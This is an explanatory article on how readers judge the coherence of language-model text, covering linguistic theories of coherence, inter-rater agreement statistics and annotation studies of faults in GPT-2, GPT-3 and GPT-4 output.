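# How readers judge the coherence of machine-generated text and recognise AI writing

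## What does it mean for a text to be coherent?

A text is coherent when its parts fit together so that a reader can make sense of the whole. Linguists and philosophers had studied coherence for decades before computers could produce a readable page. The subject now has a new use because people read a great deal of prose written by large language models, programs that learn from huge collections of text how to continue a piece of writing. Readers judge whether such prose holds together and develops towards a point, and whether a machine wrote it. Researchers have measured both judgements, but their results are hard to follow without some vocabulary from linguistics and a few statistics.

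### Cohesion and coherence

Coherence is easily confused with cohesion, which means the visible links between sentences, such as pronouns, repeated names and connecting words like "so" or "however". Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Coherent and Cohesive Long-form Text Generation*, borrow an image from Williams and Colomb to distinguish the two. Two sentences are cohesive when they fit together like neighbouring pieces of a jigsaw puzzle, and a text is coherent when all the pieces add up to the picture on the box.

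Explicit links between sentences are neither sufficient nor necessary for a text to be coherent. In *Notes towards a Theory of Text Coherence*, the linguist Rachel Giora (1985) discusses a passage she constructed: "Mira lives near Rona. Rona has a moustache. She went on a trip yesterday." Each sentence picks up something from the one before, but Giora points out that it is unclear what the passage is about. The handbook article *Coherence* retells an example from the linguists Brown and Yule in which a doorbell rings, one member of a couple remarks on it, and the other answers, "I'm in the bath." No pronoun, repeated noun or connecting word joins the two remarks, but the reply still makes sense because it implies that somebody else will have to get the door.

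Coherence can also be divided into local coherence, which is how well neighbouring sentences fit together, and global coherence, which is how well the whole text serves one topic or purpose. *Discourse Coherence*, a textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2025), gives an example that lacks local coherence: "John took a train from Paris to Istanbul. He likes spinach." The sentences would fit together if the second said that John had to attend a conference, because that would give a reason for the journey. Global coherence depends on the text's overall structure, such as the claim and supporting premises of a persuasive essay.

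A text can be incoherent as a whole even when each sentence connects to the one before it. Another of Giora's passages begins with Ronit, who is never home because she lives near school. It then says that school is the centre of children's social life, that Uri has missed a lot of school and never showed up at tennis, and that Orit has given up chess. Adjacent statements are related, but the passage drops Ronit and never settles on another subject.

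### Reinhart's three conditions

In 1980 the linguist Tanya Reinhart proposed that a coherent text must meet three conditions: cohesion, consistency and relevance. Much of the later research on machine-generated text uses her scheme, often by way of *A Novel Computational Modeling Foundation for Automatic Coherence Assessment* (Maimon and Tsarfaty, 2023), which restated it for computer scientists.

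Reinhart's version of cohesion requires each sentence either to refer to something in the previous sentence or to be linked to it by a relation such as cause or contrast. A connecting word may mark the relation, or the reader may have to infer it. In *COHESENTIA*, a collection of machine-generated stories with readers' ratings, Maimon and Tsarfaty (2023) give a pair that fails because the pronoun has nothing suitable to refer to: "John hid Bill's car keys. It was drunk."

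Consistency requires that all the sentences could be true together in a single world. In another of Maimon and Tsarfaty's examples, a speaker reports a father's death and adds, "That's why he has decided to smoke a pipe." The words "he" and "that's why" connect the sentences, so the pair meets the previous condition, but it is inconsistent because a dead man cannot decide to smoke. The relevant world depends on the text. In *DECOR*, a study of essays by learners of English, Zhang, Diaz and colleagues (2024) told their annotators to accept such oddities when the essay described something fictional, such as a dream.

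Relevance requires each sentence to bear on the topic of the whole text and on its context. Maimon and Tsarfaty give the example of a story about a laboratory accident, in which a chemical falls on the narrator's hand. It ends: "The professor immediately took me to the emergency bath. He is a great musician." The pronoun clearly refers to the professor, and a professor can be a musician, but the remark is irrelevant to the accident. The same two sentences might be fine in a profile of the professor. Relevance is therefore the hardest of the three conditions to check mechanically, because applying it requires first deciding what the text is about.

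Giora thought that coherence depends nearly entirely on relevance. In her view, a text coheres when a reader can take every sentence in it as a comment on one topic, and cohesion is a by-product that helps the reader find that topic. Her evidence includes a newspaper passage about how each person builds a private world. It moves from Kafka's Prague to one artist's Tel Aviv and another's Jaffa, and she finds neither referential links nor connecting words between its sentences. A defender of Reinhart could reply that an unstated "for example" joins them, but if unstated connectors count, almost any text that makes sense is cohesive, and requiring cohesion rules out very little. Giora also complains that a theory which separates cohesion from coherence is impossible to refute, because people have clear intuitions about coherence and none about cohesion. She seems right at least that counting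 links cannot settle whether a text is coherent, which is a problem for programs that score coherence partly by counting them.

### Grice and the cooperative reader

The relevance condition draws on the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim "Be relevant." In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) observed that people who talk together normally share a purpose, or at least a "mutually accepted direction", and that each expects the others to contribute what that purpose requires at that point. He called this the cooperative principle and listed relevance as one of several maxims under it.

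Grice illustrates relevance with baking. Someone mixing the ingredients for a cake does not expect a helper to hand over a good book, or even an oven cloth, although the cloth will be useful later. Relevance therefore depends on the stage the work has reached, and a true, well-made sentence can be irrelevant just because it comes too early. Grice also had a maxim against giving more information than the purpose requires, but he suspected it was unnecessary because relevance would already cover it. If so, padding is also a failure of relevance. He acknowledged that the short wording of the relevance maxim hid problems he had not solved, including how to allow for legitimate changes of subject.

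Maimon and Tsarfaty read Reinhart's condition as adopting Grice's assumption that speakers are cooperative. Hearers rely heavily on this assumption. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and Barb says that she has to work. Her reply doesn't mention the party, but Alan takes it as a "no" because he knows that going to a party is not work and assumes that she is responding to his question.

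Readers treat written text the same way. Jurafsky and Martin note that a reader faced with the traveller who likes spinach might start to wonder about a spinach shortage in France. The article *Coherence* describes this as a general human bias to assume that a text makes sense until the evidence against it is overwhelming. Readers therefore supply some of the coherence they report, and two people who fill the gaps differently can honestly give the same passage different scores.

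### One token at a time

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Text Generation*, a set of lecture notes by Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024), describes the procedure as a loop. The program starts with some text, uses the model's probabilities to choose the next token, adds that token to the end, and repeats. After the words "The professor took me to the emergency", a model might assign a probability of 70% to "room", 10% to "exit" and 1% to "bath" (the figures are invented). A program that always chooses the most likely token will write "room" every time, while one that draws at random in proportion to the probabilities will write "bath" about once in a hundred runs. Either way, the model then uses the text with the chosen word added to predict what comes next. The basic loop has no step for deleting a word or writing an outline.

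Language models can do some planning. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, reports that its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, when writing verse, picks out possible rhyming words in advance and then builds the line to reach them. In one case, described in TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, the researchers could detect the word "rabbit", a rhyme for "grab it", inside the model at the break between the two rhyming lines. That plan covered a single line of verse, whereas an essay that works towards a conclusion needs a plan that holds for pages.

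### Quality and authorship

In 2018, a reader who found a passage incoherent usually had good reason to suspect that a machine had written it. Cho and colleagues wrote that year that readers could easily tell generated text from real text, and argued that the main reason was the generated text's poor local and global consistency.

That shortcut only works while machines write badly and people write well, and people often don't write well. Lai and Tetreault (2018), in *Discourse Coherence in the Wild*, collected ordinary human writing: forum posts, business reviews, and emails from Hillary Clinton's office and from the energy company Enron. Their expert raters judged 27% of the reviews and 47% of the forum posts to be low in coherence. One low-scoring email goes from an alibi and a mask to the chairmanship of a House subcommittee, then closes with New Year wishes. Its recipient presumably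 knew what the alibi was about, but a stranger wouldn't. In the learners' essays that Zhang and colleagues studied, 446 of 1,352 sentences failed to fit what came before. All of this writing would pass a test of authorship, even the parts that would fail a test of quality.

Machine-generated text can be coherent and still be recognisable as AI writing. Even among the stories that the older model GPT-3 wrote for the CoheSentia collection, more received high coherence scores than low ones. A coherent text may still contain habits of wording that reveal its origin, because those habits need not make it less coherent.

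Researchers also score judgements of authorship and coherence differently. Who or what wrote a text is a matter of fact, so a reader can be wrong about it even if everyone else agrees with them. There is no such fact for checking a coherence rating, and the nearest thing to a right answer is what other careful readers say. Studies of quality therefore mostly report agreement and correlation, while studies of authorship report accuracy and false positives.

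### Agreement, correlation and accuracy

Suppose two readers each label 100 passages as coherent or incoherent, with these results:

| | Reader B: coherent | Reader B: incoherent |
|---|---|---|
| Reader A: coherent | 70 | 10 |
| Reader A: incoherent | 10 | 10 |

They agree on 80 passages out of 100, which sounds impressive. But each of them calls 80% of the passages coherent, and two people handing out labels at random in those proportions would agree 68% of the time anyway (0.8 × 0.8 for "coherent" plus 0.2 × 0.2 for "incoherent"). Cohen's kappa counts only the agreement beyond chance:

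kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. If each reader had called only half the passages coherent, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 80 matches would have given a kappa of 0.60. For ratings on an ordered scale, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which penalises near misses less than larger disagreements. With the common quadratic weights, a disagreement of two points counts four times as heavily as a disagreement of one.

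Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For the table above it is 0.38, almost the same as kappa. Researchers like it because it works with any number of readers, even when some of them skipped some of the texts.

Reported kappa values vary widely. Zhang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.83 between two experienced English teachers who marked sentences as coherent or incoherent. Lai and Tetreault, who used a weighted kappa, got between 0.18 and 0.39 from experts and between 0.06 and 0.16 from untrained online workers. Differences in the task probably explain much of this gap. The teachers had a tutorial and specific criteria, judged one sentence at a time, and reached 0.83 on a trial batch of only 72 sentences. Lai and Tetreault's raters scored whole texts from a general description, because the researchers wanted the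 experts to use their own judgement. A low kappa can result from careless reading or from a question that sensible people answer differently.

Correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. If five stories contain 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 faults, and readers rate them 5, 4, 4, 2 and 1, the correlation is −0.96, because ratings fall in nearly a straight line as faults increase. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation that such a line accounts for, so a program whose scores correlate with readers' ratings at 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation in those ratings. Correlation doesn't measure whether the scores themselves match. If one reader gives three stories 1, 2 and 3 and another gives them 3, 4 and 5, their scores correlate perfectly even though the second reader rates every story two points higher.

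Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, and it means little unless we know how well guessing would do. When half the texts in a test are machine-generated, random guessing gets about 50% right. A reader who sorts 12 out of 20 texts correctly has 60% accuracy, but guessing does at least that well about one time in four. With 200 texts, guessing would reach at least 60% only about three times in a thousand. The baseline also changes when some labels are more common than others. On the Clinton emails, a program that gave every text the most common of three coherence labels would be right 55.5% of the time.

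The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that a person or program wrongly attributes to a machine. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI text and has a false positive rate of 5%. If 100 of 1,000 essays are machine-written, it will flag 90 of those and 45 of the 900 human ones. Its accuracy is 94.5%, but a third of the essays it flags were written by people. If only 20 of the 1,000 essays were machine-written, it would flag 18 of those and 49 human ones.

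## Which faults do readers mark, and which lower their rating most?

Between 2020 and 2023, several research groups asked readers to mark the faults in machine-generated passages, because a coherence score such as 2 out of 5 does not show what went wrong. Some groups also collected an overall rating to see which faults lowered it most. The passages came from GPT-2, GPT-3 and other models of those years, so the fault counts do not describe the models people use in 2026.

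Stories from the start of this period often failed in several ways at once. Guan and Huang (2020), in *UNION*, examined 381 unreasonable short stories by GPT-2 and similar models, each labelled by seven readers. The readers found conflicting logic in 67.5% of the stories, unrelated events or keywords in 56.2%, and repeated plots in 44.1%. About three-quarters of the stories had more than one type of fault. In one example in the paper, a man named Jack "was going to get drunk and get drunk", the bartender tells him that it is time to leave, and Jack starts drinking only after that. A low score for that story wouldn't show whether the reader objected to the repetition or to the order of events.

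### Faults in machine-written news

Dou, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?*, ran a much larger study called Scarecrow. They gave a model the first sentence of a news article from January 2020 and had it write the paragraph that followed. They used four models. GPT-2 Small has 117 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), GPT-2 XL and Grover have 1.5 billion each, and GPT-3 has 175 billion. Grover has the same design as GPT-2 XL, but its makers trained it on news. The researchers also mixed in the journalists' own paragraphs without telling readers which were which.

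The readers were crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, and they had to pass a long training test first. For each problem they found, they highlighted the shortest stretch of text that contained it, chose a type of fault from a list, graded its severity from 1 to 3 and explained their objection. Ten workers read each paragraph. In total, the workers read 1,308 paragraphs, marked 41,862 stretches of text and made 13,056 annotations, where an annotation is one worker's reading of one paragraph.

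The ten types came from pilot rounds in which workers criticised paragraphs without fixed categories. The table gives an example of each type, mostly from the training material, and the average number of marks that ten readers per paragraph made in 50 paragraphs by GPT-3.

| Type | Example | Marks in 50 GPT-3 paragraphs | Change with model size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-prompt | The opening sentence is about dogs, the next about dentists | 167 | Fell, then levelled off |
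| Grammar and usage | "explaining how cats feel emoticons" | 126 | Fell, then levelled off |
| Redundant | "poor service or service that is bad" | 115 | Rose in larger models |
| Incoherent | A mother "drew a map of it on her toast" | 97 | Fell |
| Self-contradiction | A company plans layoffs but no cut in working hours | 61 | Rose in larger models |
| Commonsense | "The dress was made at the spa." | 39 | Fell |
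| Encyclopedic | "Japanese Prime Minister Justin Trudeau" | 14 | Fell |
| Bad math | £1,000 converted to $18,868 | 9 | Levelled off |
| Needs Google | A named artist whom the reader would have to look up | 483 | Highest in human text |
| Technical jargon | "photovoltaic" | 101 | Highest in human text |

Dou and colleagues do not count the last two types as errors, because a true and well-written sentence can contain a name that the reader has to look up. Larger models made fewer mistakes of fact and common sense, and wrote fewer baffling passages. Size made much less difference to how well they stayed on the subject. GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2 XL and Grover, strayed from the opening sentence about as much as the better of the two.

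The rise in self-contradiction may be a side effect of greater coherence. GPT-2 Small contradicted itself least of all the models, and Dou and colleagues suggest that its text was too incoherent to make a clear claim and then reverse it.

GPT-3 repeated itself about as often as GPT-2 Small, but at greater length. GPT-2 Small repeated words, as in "dogs are starting to start", while GPT-3 tended to repeat ideas. One GPT-3 paragraph advises the reader to think about the task and not about productivity, then about being productive and not about being *more* productive. This repetition is harder to mark because no phrase is a straightforward duplicate.

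Some of these faults came from how the program picked words rather than from the model itself. When the program drew at random from a wide range of possible next words, GPT-3's text wandered off the subject more and repeated itself less. When it always took the most likely word, the text wandered less and repeated itself more, and readers marked more errors in it than in text from the much smaller GPT-2 XL. The researchers then added a frequency penalty, which lowers a word's chance of being picked each time the text uses it. That change alone turned GPT-3's worst setting into its best, and readers marked about as few errors in its paragraphs as in the journalists'.

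### How reliable are the marks?

That tie with the journalists disappeared when one of the researchers reread 160 of the marks, half on the best GPT-3 text and half on the human text, and judged whether each had found a real fault. After adjusting for how common each type was, Dou and colleagues estimated that 48% of the marks on GPT-3's text were legitimate, against 9% of those on the human text. The estimate excludes marks on links and advertisements left over from the web page in the journalists' paragraphs. People looking for faults evidently find some in sound writing too, so texts with equal counts of marks can differ greatly in quality.

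The problem persists despite better tools and training. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reports a similar check on 108 marks that crowd workers made in texts generated from structured data. The researchers accepted only 45.3% of the marks, although the workers had passed a qualification test.

Readers also miss many faults. Of the words that a typical Scarecrow reader labelled as off-prompt, 88% were also marked by at least one of the other nine readers, so that label was usually credible. But that reader caught only 31% of the off-prompt words that the other nine found between them. The share was 9% for self-contradictions and 2% for violations of common sense. A self-contradiction is harder to notice than a sudden change of topic, such as from dogs to dentists, because the reader has to remember the earlier statement.

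Scarecrow's published figures overstate how much readers agree. Dou and colleagues report Krippendorff's alpha from 0.71 to 0.99, with the highest value for bad math. But readers left 99% of words unmarked for bad math, so two people would agree on nearly every word even if they never marked the same mistake. Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) argue in *SNAC* that the figures were not corrected for such chance agreement. When they recomputed alpha with the correction for three randomly chosen readers, it averaged 0.14 across fault types.

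Scarecrow is still good evidence of which faults were common, because ten readers together find many more faults than one reader does. It doesn't show which faults would lower a reader's rating most. The workers graded the severity of each fault, but the researchers left a full analysis of those grades to others, and nobody gave the paragraphs overall ratings.

### Missing context in long summaries

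Goyal and colleagues collected overall ratings for summaries of novels and film scripts. Two GPT-3 models and a smaller model, BART, wrote the summaries, which were about 35 or 40 sentences long. Three of the researchers and eleven trained crowd workers marked about 9,600 stretches of text in 160 summaries. On average, a summary contained about 30 coherence faults.

Most of these faults left out something the reader needed to follow the story. In a summary of *A Tale of Two Cities*, Miss Manette wants to find her father, and "Mr. Lorry explains" where he is, although Mr Lorry has not been introduced. The next paragraph opens in a courtroom, where Mr Darnay, who has not been introduced either, stands accused of treason. Readers marked both men as characters without an introduction, and the courtroom as an abrupt change of scene. Another common fault was a reference to something not mentioned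 earlier. In one summary, the artist John Fenwick writes a letter of sympathy to a woman about "her husband's suicide", but the summary has not mentioned the suicide before. Contradictions made up a smaller fourth category. Repetition, bad grammar and unclear pronouns each had their own label, and Goyal and colleagues classed all three as language errors.

The same kind of model made different mistakes when given a different task. Goyal and colleagues gave GPT-3 the opening lines of three summaries and asked it to complete each as a 500-word story. It introduced its few new characters properly and hardly ever referred to events it hadn't told, but it repeated itself. In its story about Manette, she inherits a run-down house, renovates it with help from friends and is happy there, and then the text tells all of this again. A summary has to fit in characters and events from a long book, whereas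 a story can get by with very few, so the faults on a list like this one reflect the task as well as the model.

Missing context was still the main complaint when GPT-4 wrote the summaries. In *BooookScore*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had four experienced proofreaders read GPT-4's summaries of 100 newly published books, highlight anything confusing and write down the question it raised, such as "Who is this mysterious man?" The books were too long for GPT-4 to process at once, so the researchers split the text into pieces and tried two ways of combining the results. The figures are faults per 100 sentences.

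| Fault | Running summary, updated after each piece | Separate summaries, merged |
|---|---|---|
| Person or thing not explained | 7.3 | 3.7 |
| Event not explained | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Reason or motive missing | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Sudden jump in time or perspective | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Repetition | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| Detail that adds nothing to the plot | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Contradiction | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Spelling, grammar or ambiguous wording | 0.8 | 0.7 |

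Language errors had become the rarest type. By one measure, the marks were also more reliable than Scarecrow's. When proofreaders checked marks on books they had not annotated themselves, they accepted 79.7% of them. This test was easier than Scarecrow's, though, because the second reader saw the first reader's question and only had to agree that the passage was confusing. Contradictions occurred only once per hundred sentences, but a longer story gives a model more chances to contradict earlier passages. *Lost in Stories* (2026) has since sorted contradictions into 19 types, including wrong dates and abilities that a character seems to have forgotten.

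Readers of the long summaries agreed far more about small pieces than about the whole. When three workers rated the overall coherence of 100 summaries on a five-point scale, their agreement had an alpha of only 0.19, compared with 0.48 for readers of short news summaries in a similar study. When Goyal and colleagues instead had workers mark coherence faults two to four sentences at a time, agreement on whether each piece contained a fault had an alpha of 0.69.

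Agreement on exactly which words to mark depended heavily on the type of fault. Alpha was 0.69 for characters without an introduction, 0.30 for abrupt changes of scene, 0.13 for contradictions and 0.10 for missing references. A new name is easy to spot, but readers differ in how much background they need. In a summary of *Far from the Madding Crowd*, Bathsheba decides to manage "the farm", although no earlier sentence mentions that she has one. Only one worker marked this. The others may have missed the gap or assumed that she owned a farm.

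### Five hundred stories, sentence by sentence

Raters of the CoheSentia collection also read in small steps, but the texts were much shorter. Maimon and Tsarfaty had GPT-3 suggest story titles, chose among them, and asked the model to write a coherent story for each. They used three versions of GPT-3 and collected 500 stories, which averaged six or seven sentences. They corrected the punctuation and grammar by hand before showing the stories to raters, so that superficial errors would not distract from coherence.

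Seven trained crowd workers rated the stories, and at least two of them read each story under each of two methods. In the whole-text method, a rater read the story and gave it a score from 0 to 100. In the sentence-by-sentence method, the rater saw one new sentence at a time and decided whether it was coherent in itself and with the story so far. If it wasn't, the rater chose one or more reasons from a list. The rater couldn't look ahead or change an earlier answer, and scored the whole story only after the last sentence. The researchers then converted the scores to a scale from 1 to 5.

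The reasons are everyday wordings of Reinhart's three conditions: cohesion, consistency and relevance. The table shows how well raters agreed on each reason. Raters could also choose "other".

| Reason for rejecting a sentence | Condition | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't make sense | Cohesion | 0.83 |
| It discusses something not yet introduced | Cohesion | 0.66 |
| Its relation to earlier sentences doesn't make sense | Cohesion | 0.60 |
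| It conflicts with earlier information | Consistency | 0.80 |
| It conflicts with knowledge of the world | Consistency | 0.73 |
| It is irrelevant to the title | Relevance | 0.63 |
| It is irrelevant to the story so far | Relevance | 0.62 |

A five-sentence story called "The Unforgiving Road" illustrates the method. All three raters accepted its first three sentences, which describe a road that leads nowhere, winds on forever, and is full of potholes and dust. The fourth sentence says that the sun never shone on the road, "and the wind always blew it away". All three raters rejected it for the same reason, that its relation to the earlier sentences didn't make sense.

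The fifth sentence begins, "He also felt angry all the time with his friend". Neither the man nor the friend has appeared before, and the story no longer mentions the road. All three raters rejected this sentence too, on the grounds that it mentioned something not yet introduced and was irrelevant to the story so far. Two added that its relation to earlier sentences made no sense, and one of those two also found it irrelevant to the title. The third thought instead that it conflicted with earlier information. Their final scores were 2, 2 and 3.

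The raters agreed completely about which sentences failed but only partly about why. The same pattern holds across the collection. For individual sentences, alpha was 0.88 for cohesion as a group and 0.86 for consistency, but 0.76 for relevance. Maimon and Tsarfaty suggest that readers differ over relevance because some supply a link that makes the detail fit.

Raters also agreed more closely on the final story scores when they read sentence by sentence, with an alpha of 0.86 compared with 0.66 for the whole-text method. The researchers take this as a reason to prefer the sentence-by-sentence method, and it probably is better for producing consistent labels, but it may partly create the agreement that it measures. Raters who have just rejected the same four sentences out of six have the same ready basis for a score. A story's score correlated at −0.89 with the number of reasons raters gave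 for rejecting its sentences, so it reflected little besides that count, which someone reading for pleasure wouldn't keep.

Close reading also tended to raise the scores of weak stories compared with the whole-text method. Maimon and Tsarfaty think raters who examined each sentence made as much sense of it as they could.

### Do readers weigh form above content?

When Maimon and Tsarfaty looked at each group of reasons separately, a story's score correlated at −0.81 with its number of cohesion faults, −0.63 with consistency faults and −0.44 with relevance faults. They regard cohesion as part of a text's form, and they concluded that readers who assess coherence "focus on language form more than content".

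The correlations do not support that conclusion, because a correlation depends not only on how many points readers take off for a fault, but also on how common the fault is and how much its number varies from story to story. Suppose that eight stories each start with 5 points, and readers take off one point for each non-cohesive sentence and two for each irrelevant one. The stories have 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3 non-cohesive sentences, and the fourth also has an irrelevant one. Their scores are then 5, 5, 4, 2, 3, 3, 2 and 2. The correlation with the score is −0.84 for non-cohesive sentences and −0.39 for irrelevant ones. These correlations are similar to the real ones, even though the invented readers take off twice as many points for an irrelevant sentence.

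Relevance faults were much rarer than cohesion faults in CoheSentia. An appendix counts stories by score and by number of faulty sentences. The counts add up to more than the 500 stories, so they seem to treat each rater's reading of a story separately. Raters found at least one non-cohesive sentence in 536 readings and at least one irrelevant sentence in 190. They found more than five non-cohesive sentences in 40 readings, nearly all of which scored 1 or 2. Only six readings had that many irrelevant sentences. Stories with many faulty sentences therefore strengthened the correlation for cohesion much more than the one for relevance.

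The same counts allow a more direct comparison, the average score of readings with exactly one or two faulty sentences of a given kind:

| Sentences with the fault | Non-cohesive | Inconsistent | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly one | 3.68 | 3.26 | 2.96 |
| Exactly two | 2.82 | 2.73 | 2.55 |

In these figures, irrelevance goes with the lowest scores and poor cohesion with the highest, which is the opposite of the order in the correlations. Maimon and Tsarfaty write elsewhere that a non-cohesive sentence affects the final score less than an irrelevant one, but they don't reconcile this with their conclusion about form.

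The averages don't prove that irrelevance lowers ratings more, either. A reader who marks one sentence as irrelevant may also mark other faults, often in the same sentence. The angry man in "The Unforgiving Road" counts against cohesion because nobody introduced him and against relevance because he has nothing to do with the road. A story with one non-cohesive sentence might have no other problem. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare stories that differ only in relevance, or add a single fault to a sound story and measure how far the score drops.

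Another difficulty is that two of the list's three cohesion reasons are complaints about meaning, namely that the sentence doesn't make sense and that its relation to earlier sentences doesn't make sense. Across "The Unforgiving Road", the three raters gave eight cohesion reasons and four relevance reasons, though the story's most obvious fault is surely that it changes the subject. If cohesion had meant only missing links, such as a pronoun with nothing to refer to, some of those eight reasons would have been counted in other categories.

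The form of a text usually includes its grammar and punctuation, but the researchers had already corrected those by hand. Their stories therefore can't show whether readers mind a misplaced comma more than a pointless sentence.

Weaker agreement about relevance explains only a little of the gap between the correlations for cohesion and relevance. When readers disagree about which sentences have a fault, the count is noisy, and noise weakens the correlation. The usual correction divides the correlation by the square root of the count's reliability. The alphas for the number of faulty sentences per story were 0.90 for cohesion and 0.77 for relevance. If we treat these as reliabilities, the correlations are still far apart after correction, at about −0.85 and −0.50. The scarcity of irrelevant sentences and the overlap between categories are more likely explanations.

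Readers also miss some irrelevant sentences. Shen, Mistica and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Document Coherence Modelling*, made incoherent passages by replacing one sentence of a Wikipedia introduction with a sentence from a similar article. They inspected 100 of these passages and found that in 27 the only problem was a false statement. In one example, a passage about a tower with 37 floors includes a sentence that puts it on the beachfront, on the east side of Collins Avenue. A reader who doesn't know the building has no reason to object, so a count of relevance faults includes only the inserted sentences that readers can recognise.

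The summaries of novels and films offer a better test of how language errors affect ratings, because Goyal and colleagues did not change the grammar. They compared each worker's overall rating with the number of faults that worker marked. Language errors correlated with the rating at −0.34 and coherence faults at −0.26, and the researchers concluded that readers concentrate on language when they judge a whole text. But the difference is small, and both correlations are weak. Squared, they account for about 12% and 7% of the variation in ratings. The results for individual fault types don't all fit the conclusion either. Missing references, which are a coherence fault, had the strongest correlation of any type, at −0.29, followed by unclear pronouns at −0.24 and repetition at −0.21. Abrupt changes of scene hardly correlated with the rating, although they were common in the generated summaries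 and distinguished them from human ones.

### Estimating what each fault costs

Researchers can set the penalty for each fault themselves instead of measuring how much it lowers readers' ratings. The annotation guide for *OpenMEVA* (2021), a collection of rated stories, specified how many points to deduct for each type of fault, such as one or two for a repetitive plot. Scores made this way are easier to compare, but they reflect the researchers' opinion of what matters.

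Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, estimated how many points each type of error takes off a reader's rating. They collected 900 responses to requests for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by 2023 models and some by people. One group of crowd workers checked each response for ten types of error, while a different group rated its quality from 1 to 5 by their own standards. The researchers then used a regression to estimate the effect of each error on the rating when the other errors stay the same.

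Refusing a reasonable request lowered ratings the most. Factual errors and misrepresenting information in the request lowered them much less. Four of the ten fault types had a weight of zero in the regression, but these were also the rarest, each present in fewer than 1% of responses. The zeros probably mean that readers hardly ever met these faults, rather than that they don't mind them. Bad grammar was too rare in these responses for a fair test.

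Fault marks and scores are more independent when separate groups give them. In CoheSentia, the same person gave both, so a bad mood or a bad first impression could lead them to mark more faults and give a lower score. Hosking and colleagues found signs of a similar effect when they included some responses that a model had written for a different request. Readers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, although neither fault depends on the request. The readers had apparently decided that the responses were bad and then found more wrong with them.

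Readers' overall preferences also don't always depend on the number of faults. In the study of GPT-4's book summaries, the running summaries had more than twice as many marked faults as the merged ones, but readers sometimes preferred them because they were more detailed. Chang and colleagues found no correlation between readers' preferences for whole summaries and a program's estimate of how many sentences were free of coherence faults.

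Crowd workers tended to overlook factual errors and misrepresentations of the request, and they overlooked more of them when the response sounded confident. Hosking and colleagues found this by having models answer in either an authoritative or a hesitant manner and comparing the workers' marks with their own careful ones. Responses that sounded more assertive also got higher quality ratings, with a correlation of 0.68. The tone may have raised the ratings, or the better responses may have sounded more confident. The researchers say that their data can't easily separate the two.

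## Why can a fluent text seem to have no direction?

A text can seem to go nowhere because it drifts away from its topic, or because it stays on the topic and makes no progress. Either can happen in prose without a single awkward sentence. Here is an invented passage that drifts:

> (1) The town library will close on Mondays from next month because the council has cut its budget. (2) The cut is about equal to the salary of one librarian. (3) Librarians often train in the care of old books, which need a cool, dry room. (4) A cool, dry room is also the best place to store onions. (5) Onions keep for several months if air can move around them.

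Sentence 3 strays a little from the topic, but a cooperative reader can still hope that the text will return to the closure, perhaps to say that the old books will suffer. After sentence 4, that hope is no longer reasonable. Each sentence takes up something from the one before, as in Giora's passage about Ronit and the school, so the reader can follow each step from libraries to onions without seeing the purpose of the move.

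Another invented passage opens with the same sentence and never leaves the library:

> (1) The town library will close on Mondays from next month because the council has cut its budget. (2) The change will affect people who use the library on Mondays. (3) On Mondays, visitors will no longer be able to borrow books. (4) Opening hours matter to anyone who relies on a library. (5) When a library opens less often, its readers have fewer chances to visit.

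The point where a reader loses the thread is harder to identify here. Sentence 2 could begin a point about who these people are. Sentence 3 repeats what the reader already knows, and by sentence 4 most readers will have stopped expecting anything new. No sentence is out of place, but sentences 2 to 5 could come in almost any order, and a reader who skipped them would miss nothing. A sentence saying that a free legal clinic meets in the library on Mondays would have given the passage a point to develop.

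The Monday passage meets all three of Reinhart's conditions, because its sentences are connected, could all be true together and are relevant to the topic. It fails Grice's stricter standard, which requires a remark to contribute what the conversation needs at that stage. A program that checks only whether a text stays on topic would therefore find fault with the onion passage but not the Monday passage.

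### Why early models drifted

Early models often drifted, and "off-prompt" was the error that Scarecrow's readers marked most often in GPT-3's news paragraphs. One likely cause is that words far back in the text had too little influence on the next word. *Coherence boosting* (Whitammer, Wang and Jojic, 2021) illustrates this with a short invented conversation. A speaker introduces herself as Natasha. After a little chat, the other person asks for her name again, and she replies, "Oh, you forgot already? My name is". DialoGPT, a version of GPT-2 for conversation, gave "Alex" a probability of 1.9% as the next word and "Natasha" only 1.7%.

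The introduction did have an effect. When the researchers removed the earlier part of the conversation, the probability of "Natasha" was 0.0042%, so the introduction had made the name about 400 times more likely. That still wasn't enough to put it first. The researchers' remedy, coherence boosting, runs the model once with the whole text and once with only the most recent part. It then favours the words that the distant text made more likely:

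new score = probability given the whole text × √(probability given the whole text / probability given the recent part)

For "Natasha", the square root is about 20. After the program rescales the scores to add up to 100%, "Natasha" has 20.5% and "Alex" has 2.2%. This example uses the square root, but a user can make the correction stronger or weaker.

Whitammer and colleagues trace the problem to training. A model trains by predicting each word in a long stretch of text from the words before it. It has only a few words to go on near the start and hundreds near the end, but all the predictions count equally. Predicting from a few recent words is easier to learn, and distant words rarely make a difference. The model therefore gets little practice in using distant words, although keeping an article on its subject depends on them throughout.

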